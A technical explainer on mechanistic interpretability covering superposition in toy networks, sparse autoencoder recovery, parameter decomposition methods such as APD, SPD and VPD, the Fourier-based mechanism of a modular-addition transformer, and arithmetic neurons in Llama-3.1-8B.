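The threshold for sharing dimensions is a kurtosis of k = 3. At or below it, the D most important features can each take a full dimension and the network ignores the rest. Above it, features share dimensions if their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is set so that the capacities add up to D. Features more important than λ still get their own dimensions. Sparse features have high kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread uniformly around zero, k = 1.8/p, so sharing becomes possible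 below p = 0.6. At p = 0.2, k is 9 and features with importance between λ/4 and λ share dimensions.

In this network, a feature can have a capacity of 1, meaning it has a dimension to itself, and still be spread over many neurons. Each neuron squares its input, and the network sums the results with equal weights, so its output is ‖Wx‖² plus a constant. Rotating the hidden layer leaves the length of Wx unchanged, so the task does not favour the neurons' axes over any others, even though the neurons are nonlinear.

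How features overlap also affects how much a rotation can help. In the compression networks of Elhage and colleagues, features often form small groups that don't interfere with each other, so a suitable rotation leaves each coordinate mixing only a few features. In the squaring network, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group, and each coordinate mixes many of them under any rotation.

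### Neurons that compute absolute values

A fair test of the neuron basis needs a task that requires the hidden layer's nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to the hidden layer of the compression network. The features then lined up with neurons, but the task didn't require the ReLU, and training bypassed it where possible. If the hidden layer had biases, for example, training made them positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

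They therefore changed the task. The features now take values between −1 and 1 when active, and the network has to output the absolute value of each:

h = ReLU(W₁x),  y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons can compute an absolute value, with one handling positive inputs and the other negative inputs. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. Describing this network neuron by neuron gives a complete and correct account of the computation, although there are two neurons for every feature.

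The main experiment used 100 features and 40 neurons, which could handle only 20 features without sharing neurons. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before. Elhage and colleagues used plots of the weights to judge how many features each neuron served, and called a neuron monosemantic if it served only one.

| Probability that a feature is active | Neurons |
|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.3 | All monosemantic |
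| 0.1 | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | A small number highly polysemantic, serving features of low importance |
| 0.01 and 0.003 | More of them polysemantic, and more strongly mixed |
| 0.001 | All highly polysemantic |

Neurons are the correct units when features are active on 30% of inputs or more, and nearly correct at 10%. From 3% down to 1%, the most important features tend to keep their own neurons, but many of the others do not. At 0.1%, no neuron stands for a single feature. These percentages come from one task with one ratio of features to neurons, so they are not cut-offs for real networks.

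The trend fits some observations of real networks. Elhage and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and suggest that higher-level features, such as floppy ears, are rarer than edges. This would also explain why participants in Colin and colleagues' experiments benefited more from dictionary directions in deeper layers. Many features of text are rarer still. For example, a minor public figure is probably mentioned in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

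At intermediate sparsity, many neurons in the toy network have a large weight for one feature and small weights for one or more others. The inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly nearly all contain its main feature, and the other features show up only at weaker activations. A test based on the top examples would therefore make the neuron look more selective than it is.

Some of the polysemantic neurons can be understood only together with other neurons. In one pattern that Elhage and colleagues traced, a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B, and output weights of 1/2 for A and 2 for B. If B is −1, the neuron's activation is 1/2, which contributes the correct value of 1 to B's output and only 1/4 to A's. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which contributes the correct value of 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's, although B is absent. A second neuron,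 also driven by A, pushes B's output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. Anyone who studied the first neuron alone would conclude that A strongly affects B's output.

Even when every neuron is polysemantic, the neurons may retain a simple structure. Elhage and colleagues tested the compression network with a ReLU hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. When p was 0.04 or lower, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. Each feature could therefore be described by naming two neurons, which would not have been possible after a random rotation.

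### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

In these experiments, neurons became polysemantic when rare features outnumbered the available dimensions. Neurons can also become polysemantic when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to the network's random initial weights.

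The main example is another network that compresses and rebuilds its input, but with at least as many hidden units as features. Each training input contains exactly one active feature. The loss includes an L1 sparsity penalty on the hidden activations, as in SAEs. Learning to represent a feature increases each weight in proportion to its current size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until one unit represents the feature. This is usually the unit that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

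Two features sometimes start out with their largest weights on the same unit. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere and one has to move to another unit. If the signs are opposite, the unit is positive for one feature and negative for the other, and the output ReLU removes the negative values. Sharing the unit then adds nothing to the loss, so training doesn't separate the features.

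Any two features are most strongly associated with the same one of m units with probability 1/m, and they have opposite signs on that unit half the time. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so about n²/(4m) units should end up shared by two features with opposite signs. For 256 features, that is 64 shared units in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with layers in this range matched the formula fairly closely.

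This set-up favours accidental collisions because two features never occur together, so the loss never penalises the network for being unable to represent both at once. If they did sometimes co-occur, training might separate them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) provides some indirect support for this. It repeats the original compression experiment with 20 independent features, 20 hidden dimensions and no L1 penalty. With each feature active 1% of the time, about 82% of the features shared dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Regularisation is not the only possible cause of these collisions, since Lecomte and colleagues also obtained incidental polysemanticity from noise in the neurons.

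Features that share a unit by accident have a capacity of 1/2, like an antipodal pair in a crowded layer. Capacity below 1 therefore shows that features overlap, but not that the layer ran out of room. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the subject, a list of polysemantic neurons is therefore not enough to show that a layer holds more features than it has units. A researcher has to demonstrate that more features can be recovered from the layer than it has units.

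### Recovering the true features with a dictionary

Toy networks also allow a direct test of sparse autoencoders, because the researcher can compare each dictionary direction with the true features. Bal trained a compression network with eight hidden dimensions on 32 features of decreasing importance, each active 5% of the time. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well. No dictionary could recover the ten, since they were hardly present in the hidden layer. A rotated basis would have only eight axes, so at most eight of the 22 features could have their own axis.

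Bal then trained SAEs with 128 units on the hidden layer. Some used the usual L1 penalty, while others used TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A feature counted as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some dictionary direction, ignoring the sign. The table gives averages over three training runs. L0 is the average number of units active on one input.

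| Dictionary | L0 | Reconstruction loss | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The best dictionary found every feature that the network had kept, which the hidden coordinates could not have done. But among the TopK dictionaries, those with the lowest reconstruction loss recovered the fewest features. An average input contains only 1.6 active features, so a dictionary with 13 active units can rebuild the activations accurately from directions that match none of the true features. A researcher working on a real network can measure the reconstruction loss but not the recovery rate. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) also reports that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns incorrect features.

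The result for k = 4 is more reliable than the one for k = 13. When Bal retrained both dictionaries with stricter control over the numerical calculations, the k = 4 dictionary again recovered all 22 features, while the k = 13 dictionary recovered 18, far more than before.

A dictionary unit can match a feature's direction and still fail to detect the feature. When Bal presented each feature on its own to the k = 4 dictionary, the matched units for two of the 22 features never fired, despite cosine similarities above 0.999. Each of these features belonged to an antipodal pair for which the dictionary had learned only one direction. Because SAE activations cannot be negative, the unit fired only for the other feature in the pair. A plain coordinate along the same axis would have registered both features, one as a positive number and the other as a negative one.

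*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a stricter definition of full recovery, which requires the dictionary's activations to equal the true feature values, except that they may be in a different order and include extra units that stay at zero. The two silent units fail this test. Dictionary units can also be polysemantic, which *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes to features that often occur together.

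A transcoder can also depart from a network's real mechanism when some of the training data are repeated. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example using a network that computes absolute values. When that network has enough neurons, its real mechanism is a pair of neurons for each feature, so the neuron basis describes it more faithfully than the transcoder does.

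## Toy networks with more functions than neurons

A dictionary of directions describes what a layer represents, but not which weights do the computing. In the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues, rare features shared neurons, so no single neuron's weights belonged to one feature. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that divides up the weights themselves instead, and tested it on a network that has to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

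### The task and the neuron-per-function baseline

Each input is a list of 100 numbers. Each number is zero with probability 0.99 and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1, so an input has one nonzero number on average. The network has to output y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each number x_i.

The network resembles one block of a transformer. A fixed matrix W_E gives each input its own random direction, of length 1, in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. An MLP with 50 ReLU neurons reads from the stream and adds its result back, and W_U, the transpose of W_E, reads out the answer:

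ŷ = W_U W_E x + W_U W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x).

The first term comes from the residual connection, which roughly reproduces x because random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The MLP therefore has to compute the 100 ReLUs.

The obvious solution in the neuron basis gives one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. Suppose the residual connection reproduces x exactly and each input is active with probability p. For an ignored input, the network outputs x_i, so the error is ReLU(x_i). This is nonzero only when the input is active and positive, which happens with probability p/2. In that case x_i² averages 1/3, so the expected squared error is p/6. Only half of the outputs have this error, so the expected loss averaged over all outputs is p/12, or about 0.0008 at p = 0.01.

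Neurons would be the ideal units for describing such a network, since each would compute exactly one function. But the network Braun and colleagues trained had a lower loss than this baseline and treated all 100 inputs roughly alike. When one input was 1 and the rest were 0, the matching output was about 1.6 instead of the correct 2.

Braun and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution to function i by multiplying the weight from input i to the neuron by the weight from the neuron to output i. If these weights are 0.8 and 0.5, the contribution is 0.4. In the trained network, each function drew on several neurons, and each neuron contributed to several functions.

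### Dividing the weights into components

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for components, which are vectors of the same length, that meet three requirements:

- All the components together add up to the original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any given input.
- Each component is simple, in the sense that its matrices have low rank.

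A matrix of rank one has the form uvᵀ. Its output depends only on the input's component along v and is always a multiple of u. A matrix of higher rank is a sum of several rank-one matrices.

Splitting the network into its neurons meets two of these requirements. Each neuron has one row of W_in and one column of W_out, and these pieces have rank one and add up exactly to the original matrices. In the neuron-per-function baseline, this split would also meet the requirement that few components are needed at a time, but it doesn't in the trained network because one active input uses several neurons. Braun and colleagues therefore describe a neuron-by-neuron account as perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long.

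Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the components in repeated rounds:

1. Run the original network and use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
2. Add up the components with the largest estimates and leave out the rest.
3. Run the network with only these weights, and adjust the components so that its output moves closer to the original output.

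Separate loss terms penalise any difference between the original weights and the sum of all the components, and penalise components of high rank.

The compression networks of Elhage and colleagues provide a simple test. When five features are compressed into two dimensions, each input uses only the weight matrix columns for its active features, so the correct components are five matrices, each with one column of the weight matrix and zeros elsewhere. A standard factorisation such as singular value decomposition finds at most two components. APD found all five, and their columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short.

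In the 100-function network, Braun and colleagues started with 130 components because some stop being used during training. APD learned a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used the same neurons for its function as the original network did.

They then removed half of the components at random. The output usually changed little when they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed them. The components did not separate the functions perfectly. Some also carried part of a second function, so removing them increased the error when that function's input was active.

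The result also depended on how many components the researchers allowed to be active per input. With an average of 1.28, APD spread some functions over several components, while with an average of 1, more components carried two complete functions. In a toy network, a researcher knows that about one input is active at a time, so they can choose the number to match. For a real network, nobody knows the right number in advance. APD also needs a lot of memory, because each component takes as much as the whole network.

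### Random ablations in place of a fixed number

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which need far less memory than full copies of the network. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so SPD can still separate functions in superposition.

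SPD also replaces the fixed number of active components with a very small network for each subcomponent, which predicts the subcomponent's causal importance g, between 0 and 1, on the current input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and trains so that the network's output stays the same. If g = 0, the number can be anything from 0 to 1, so the output must stay the same whether the subcomponent is present, absent or partly removed. If g = 1, the subcomponent is unchanged. A penalty on g keeps the small networks from predicting high importance for every subcomponent.

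SPD removed most of the shrinkage on the compression networks. The table compares the learned components with the true columns of the weight matrix. A perfect decomposition would score 1 on both measures.

| Network | Method | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
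| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

In the 100-function network, SPD split W_in into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. It split W_out into only 50, and nearly all of them were needed whichever input was active. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore interpret W_out as a single component of rank 50 that writes the neurons' activations into the residual stream. APD had divided W_out into 100 components that roughly matched the inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's split to a poorly chosen number of active components.

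The two methods agree about W_in and disagree about W_out. SPD's result also depends on its settings. When the penalty on causal importance was too strong, SPD split W_out into roughly one piece per input too. Bushnaq and colleagues rejected that version because it reproduced the network's output poorly. If their preferred version is right, the 50 pieces of W_out have no individual meaning. They are always active together, so any other 50 rank-one pieces with the same sum would do equally well, including the neurons' columns.

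Requiring the components to add up to the original weights also guards against feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides the same features into ever finer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the compression networks. A transcoder could keep adding more specialised features to imitate even this step. SPD used two subcomponents for the two-dimensional identity matrix and ten for the ten-dimensional one, the fewest that can add up to those matrices. APD failed on these networks.

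Both methods can also find functions spread over several layers, which no single neuron could represent. Braun and colleagues divided the 50 neurons between two MLPs, and APD still found components for the individual functions, though with more errors than before. SPD handled 102 functions computed by 51 neurons in three MLPs, but its results on the multi-layer networks varied with the random starting weights.

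### Does the network compute 100 functions?

A network performs computation in superposition when it relies on the sparsity of its inputs to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network might not depend on sparsity in this way, so they called its behaviour "compressed computation" instead. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) argued in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the network's advantage over the neuron-per-function baseline came from an unintended part of the task.

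The 100 directions in the residual stream are only nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size, so when one input is 1, the residual connection adds about 0.03 or −0.03 to every other output. The MLP can lower the loss by cancelling these errors. Its real target is therefore

ReLU(x_i) + Σ_j M_ij x_j,

where the mixing matrix M describes the corrections.

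To test the effect of M, Bhagat and colleagues removed the embedding and trained an MLP directly on this target, which let them set M to any size. The advantage over the baseline vanished when they set M to zero and grew with the size of M until M became too large. A random matrix worked too, so the effect did not depend on the particular embedding.

Bhagat and colleagues tested one possible defence, that mixing only helps training find a good solution that would also work without it. They trained a network with mixing, then continued training on the task without it. The loss immediately rose to the baseline or above.

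A simplified calculation suggests why the extra work lowers the loss. Suppose that only one input is active at a time and that the MLP responds linearly to positive inputs and ignores negative ones. For positive inputs, its target is then the matrix I + M, where I is the identity, but 50 neurons can reproduce only 50 of the 100 dimensions. Without mixing, every dimension matters equally, so the network fails at half of the task and the expected loss is p/12, the same as the baseline. Mixing makes some dimensions matter more than others, so the network can drop the 50 that matter least. With random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the expected loss falls to roughly 0.06p, close to the loss of the trained network. Bhagat and colleagues found that the directions of the trained neurons lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M has its largest eigenvalues, which fits this explanation, but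 they had not fully worked out the mechanism.

The objection weakens the claim that the network is an example of computation in superposition, and therefore the claim that it tests whether these methods can take such computation apart. It does not invalidate the decompositions, because the components still have to reproduce the trained weights, whatever those weights compute. The objection also makes individual neurons look like better units. Without the mixing, trained networks did no better than a network with 50 neurons that each compute one function. Even with the mixing, networks trained on inputs active at least 20% of the time tended to have a dedicated neuron for about half of the inputs.

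### Training that does make functions share neurons

A network can in principle compute more functions than it has neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, constructed a one-layer MLP that uses superposition to compute the logical AND of every pair of its input features, up to a small error. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, computing m features requires at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. For large m, that minimum is far less than one neuron per feature. Neither result shows which weights training will produce. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the pairwise AND task and reported dense circuits.

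In the 100-function task, the squared error is part of the problem, because it penalizes ignoring half of the functions relatively lightly. An error of 1 on one output and 0 on another gives a total loss of 1 whether the loss uses squares or fourth powers. An error of 0.75 on both gives a total of 1.13 with squares but only 0.63 with fourth powers. Researchers have since removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error. The resulting network computes all 100 functions about equally well, though its outputs are too small.

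Each input in this network switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and the output weights identify the input from that set. When the researchers moved the activations from one input's neurons to another's, the network generally produced the output for the second input. Each function corresponds to a set of neurons rather than a single neuron, much like the pairs of neurons that Elhage and colleagues found in a compression network. The researchers intend to use the network to test parameter decomposition, since they now largely know how it works.

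### From toy tasks to small language models

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers. They first applied it to a toy transformer with an induction head, an attention mechanism that continues a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token when it last appeared. SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, they found subcomponents for concepts such as golf and basketball.

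*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a complete small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its version of the method, VPD, adds adversarial ablations. VPD searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand that removal. If two subcomponents cancel each other, for example, removing both is harmless but removing one is not, so VPD should count both as important.

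The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. That is fewer than the 12,288 neurons in the model's MLPs, even though the subcomponents also cover its attention layers. On average, 205 were needed at each token.

The smaller description was less accurate than the original model, which had a prediction loss of 2.71. With unimportant subcomponents randomly weakened, the loss was 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27% of its training compute. With only the important subcomponents left, the loss was 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12%. The decomposition withstood a short adversarial search reasonably well but failed completely under a longer one. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

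Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active units, VPD increased the prediction loss less than transcoders did, whether they counted units per matrix, units per MLP or active parameters. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, while standard transcoders are trained to match each layer separately. When the researchers trained the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer led consistently. It still performed better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

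Transcoders and parameter decomposition are also closely related. A transcoder feature reads along one direction and writes along another, as a rank-one subcomponent does, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows how to recast a transcoder as a parameter decomposition method. Comparing the two therefore compares one kind of learned unit with another, and does not measure how many of the model's own neurons would achieve the same prediction loss.

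## A one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113

In the toy networks so far, researchers chose the features in advance. A network that learns a mathematical task may represent the inputs in a way nobody chose, and researchers then have to discover the right units afterwards. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113.

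Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network reads the numbers a and b, followed by an equals sign. It then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and picks the answer with the highest one. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs first, and it answered nearly all the others correctly only after around 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

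The network has a 128-dimensional residual stream, one attention block with four heads, and one MLP block with 512 ReLU neurons. Removing the residual connection around the MLP leaves the accuracy unchanged. The logits are therefore approximately W_L h, where h is the vector of 512 neuron activations and W_L combines the weights that follow. Almost everything the output depends on passes through the neurons, so they are a reasonable place to look for the algorithm.

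### Addition as rotation

The network represents each number as a point on each of several circles. Each circle has a whole number k, called its frequency. The point for a lies at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so its coordinates are (cos wa, sin wa). Increasing a by 113 adds k full turns and leaves the point where it was, as arithmetic modulo 113 requires.

To add b, rotate this point by the angle wb. The rotation moves (1, 0) to (cos wb, sin wb) and (0, 1) to (−sin wb, cos wb). The point for a is cos wa times the first plus sin wa times the second, so it moves to

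(cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, cos wa sin wb + sin wa cos wb).

The new point lies at the angle w(a + b), so these two coordinates equal cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b). Both formulas multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. The attention and MLP blocks together compute these products, which a purely linear network could not do.

The network then scores each possible answer c with a second identity:

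cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc.

For each candidate answer c, cos wc and sin wc are constants, so W_L can store them as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

An ordinary 12-hour clock with k = 1 shows the steps with easier numbers. Each hour is 30°. To add 8 and 7, start from their points:

- 8 is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.87).
- 7 is at 210°, or (−0.87, −0.5).
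- The new cosine is (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0.
- The new sine is (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.87)(−0.87) ≈ 1.

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The score for answer c is the sine of 30c degrees, which is 1 for c = 3 and 0.87 for the neighbouring answers 2 and 4.

With 113 possible answers, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel when added. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely adds the scores of five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

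### What a neuron looks like in each basis

A single neuron in this network is hard to interpret by itself. The first MLP neuron's activation rises and falls with both a and b, at frequency 42. Adding 35 to a moves its point on the frequency-42 circle by 35 × 42/113 turns, or about 13.01, so the point ends up almost where it started. The neuron therefore responds almost equally when a is 3, 38, 73 or 108. A researcher who listed the inputs that activate it most would see no obvious pattern in the numbers, and might well call the neuron polysemantic.

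The Fourier basis makes the pattern simple. A weighted sum of a constant, 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves can reproduce any list of 113 numbers in exactly one way. These waves are perpendicular to one another, so changing to this basis is a rotation. It rotates only the input axes, originally one per value of a, and leaves the neurons unchanged. For a neuron that depends on both a and b, the basis consists of products of a wave in a and a wave in b.

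Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activation using sines and cosines of a single frequency and products of two of these. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), one frequency explained over 85% of the variance. These neurons fall into five groups, one for each frequency. The 44 neurons in the group for frequency k = 14, for example, have output weights in W_L that are also waves of frequency 14, with negligible amounts of any other frequency, so the grouping applies to both the neurons' inputs and their effects on the output.

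The groups are necessary because a single neuron cannot move the peak of the output wave to the correct answer. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of output weights by its activation, so a positive activation always favours the same answers, and a and b determine only how strongly. To move the peak, the network has to combine neurons whose output waves peak in different places.

W_L uses only ten directions in the 512-dimensional space of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine direction for each of five frequencies. The activations along these directions closely match cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b), which explain 93% to 98% of the variance. A layer of 512 neurons can represent ten features without superposition, so a rotation could isolate them.

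Someone reading neurons one at a time would have no reason to combine the 44 neurons at frequency 14. A sparse autoencoder is not designed to find the ten directions either, because the waves are nonzero on nearly every input and the network uses all five frequencies for every sum. The ten directions are also partly arbitrary, since rotating the cosine and sine directions of one frequency within their plane would describe the same circle equally well.

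### Testing the explanation by ablation

Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing or removing parts of the computation. Uniform guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their one-frequency approximations | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that match cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
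| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

The approximations barely change the loss, and discarding everything outside the predicted waves lowers it. Removing the ten directions makes the network worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raises the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency does no harm.

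This is strong evidence for the algorithm but a less complete account of the neurons. The first replacement does not change the 79 neurons that missed the threshold. The other tests act on waves and directions, so the evidence for groups of neurons comes mainly from their activations and weights.

Four more networks with the same architecture learned the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies varied. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports a cleaner case in which each of the 512 neurons has a single frequency. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares embeddings across architectures trained to add modulo 97. Five frequencies account for 98.5% of the embedding's energy in a transformer, but only about 75% in two networks without attention, so the sparsity of the Fourier description varies with the architecture.

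### How a group of neurons computes a wave

Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the ReLUs turn the input into the output. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this step for a related network that adds modulo 59. Its attention is fixed to average the two inputs equally.

The average of the points for a and b lies on a line through the centre of the circle at the angle θ = w(a + b)/2, where w is now 2πk/59. The MLP therefore has to double the angle. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own offset φ, responds roughly in proportion to ReLU(cos(θ + φ)), and writes a wave proportional to cos(wc + 2φ) to the answers c. Within a group, the offsets are spread almost evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral:

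∫ ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c),

taken over one full turn. This is the score the network needs. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, with a height that depends on its activation and a width that depends on its weights. One rectangle is a poor estimate of the area, so there is no point in asking which part of the sum an individual neuron computes.

The original network can vary its attention and uses a somewhat different algorithm, so the integral may not explain its MLP. The evidence is good for the fixed-attention network. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 150 more transformers and used the integral to prove limits on the MLP's error without running every input. Their explanation needs individual neurons because each has its own offset, but only the sum over a group has a simple meaning.

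### Finding a basis from activations and gradients

Nanda and colleagues could recognise the waves because the mathematics of modular addition was already familiar. The same waves do not suit every task. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier work on modular multiplication found that networks used all the ordinary frequencies, with no clear sparse structure. The paper instead writes numbers as powers of a fixed base and uses waves in the exponents. Multiplying the numbers adds their exponents, which turns the problem back into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, so 2 × 4 = 3⁶ = 1.

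A general method would have to find a good basis without such hints. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that uses both the network's activations and its gradients. It assumes that features are directions, which need not align with neurons, and that a layer has no more features than dimensions.

The method starts at the last layer, where it applies only PCA, and works backwards. For each earlier layer it has two stages:

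1. Apply PCA to the activations, drop directions that hardly vary, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Measure how a small change along each direction would affect each feature in the next layer, for every input. Rotate the axes to line up with the directions of strongest overall influence, drop those with almost no influence, and scale the others by their importance.

The second stage uses a singular value decomposition of all the gradients stacked into one matrix. This lets the Local Interaction Basis (LIB) drop a direction that doesn't affect the next layer, even if PCA would rank that direction first. Bushnaq and colleagues also hoped the rotation would leave each feature with only a few strong connections to the next layer. To test this, they estimated the strength of each connection and removed the weakest until performance fell below a set level.

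The results on modular addition were mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks with the same architecture as Nanda and colleagues and compared LIB with PCA:

- **Irrelevant directions.** In the middle layer, PCA included about 14 across the five networks and LIB only three.
- **Single frequencies.** Among the top ten directions in each layer, they counted those with over 90% of their variance explained by one Fourier wave. LIB and PCA tied in three networks, PCA led 16 to 14 in another, and LIB led 13 to 5 in the last.
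- **Connections.** To keep 99.9% accuracy, LIB needed fewer connections across the attention block in all five networks, but fewer across the MLP in only three.

One possible reason for the tie on single frequencies is that neither PCA nor LIB is designed to find waves. If two frequencies have equal variance and equal influence on the next layer, both methods can mix them.

LIB had a clearer advantage in small image classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained to about 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of all five networks. It also concentrated the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction, while PCA spread it over several. In the final layer, this direction alone ranked a random animal above a random vehicle about 93% of the time, compared with 95% for the full network. Setting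 the value along this direction to its average for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports the interpretation that the direction separates animals from vehicles.

None of these results shows that LIB improves on neurons, because the baseline was PCA. In the modular addition networks, the layers examined were before and after the MLP's 512 neurons. The image classifiers had neurons in the layers examined, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not report a matching score for those neurons.

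LIB helped little on language models. In GPT-2 small, its first four directions mainly tracked a token's position in the text, but a random sample of the others was hard to interpret. The same was true of PCA. Removing 80% to 95% of the connections in either basis raised the loss by 0.1, and LIB's advantage over PCA was small and noisy. The advantage was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model for which the researchers could use more data.

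Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to their assumption. Apollo Research, where the team developed LIB, says they left out superposition deliberately, to start with the simplest theory and to make a different bet from other researchers. Superposition would explain why a rotation that helped on small tasks failed on text, but the rotation could also have failed because features are non-linear or because strong influence on the next layer is a poor guide to meaning.

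### Using a learned subspace to find neurons in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for similar arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. They asked it questions such as which month is six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 in a form suited to ordinary decimal addition, and later converts 14 into February. It does not add modulo 12 by rotation, although language models represent the months on a circle, which would make that possible.

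To locate the addition, Feucht and colleagues used DAS, which learns directions from the effects of interventions. In the tasks with months, weekdays and hours, they could change the two inputs separately just before the MLP in layer 18, but not cleanly after it. Directions for the result became effective after that MLP, which suggested that its neurons combined the two numbers.

They then measured how much of each neuron's output vector d lies in the learned subspace for the result:

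ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖,

where the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. A value of 1 means that the neuron writes entirely within it. For addition, the subspace had 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would score about 0.06. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, scored above 0.4. Apart from one neuron for hours, every neuron that passed the threshold on the other tasks was among these 28.

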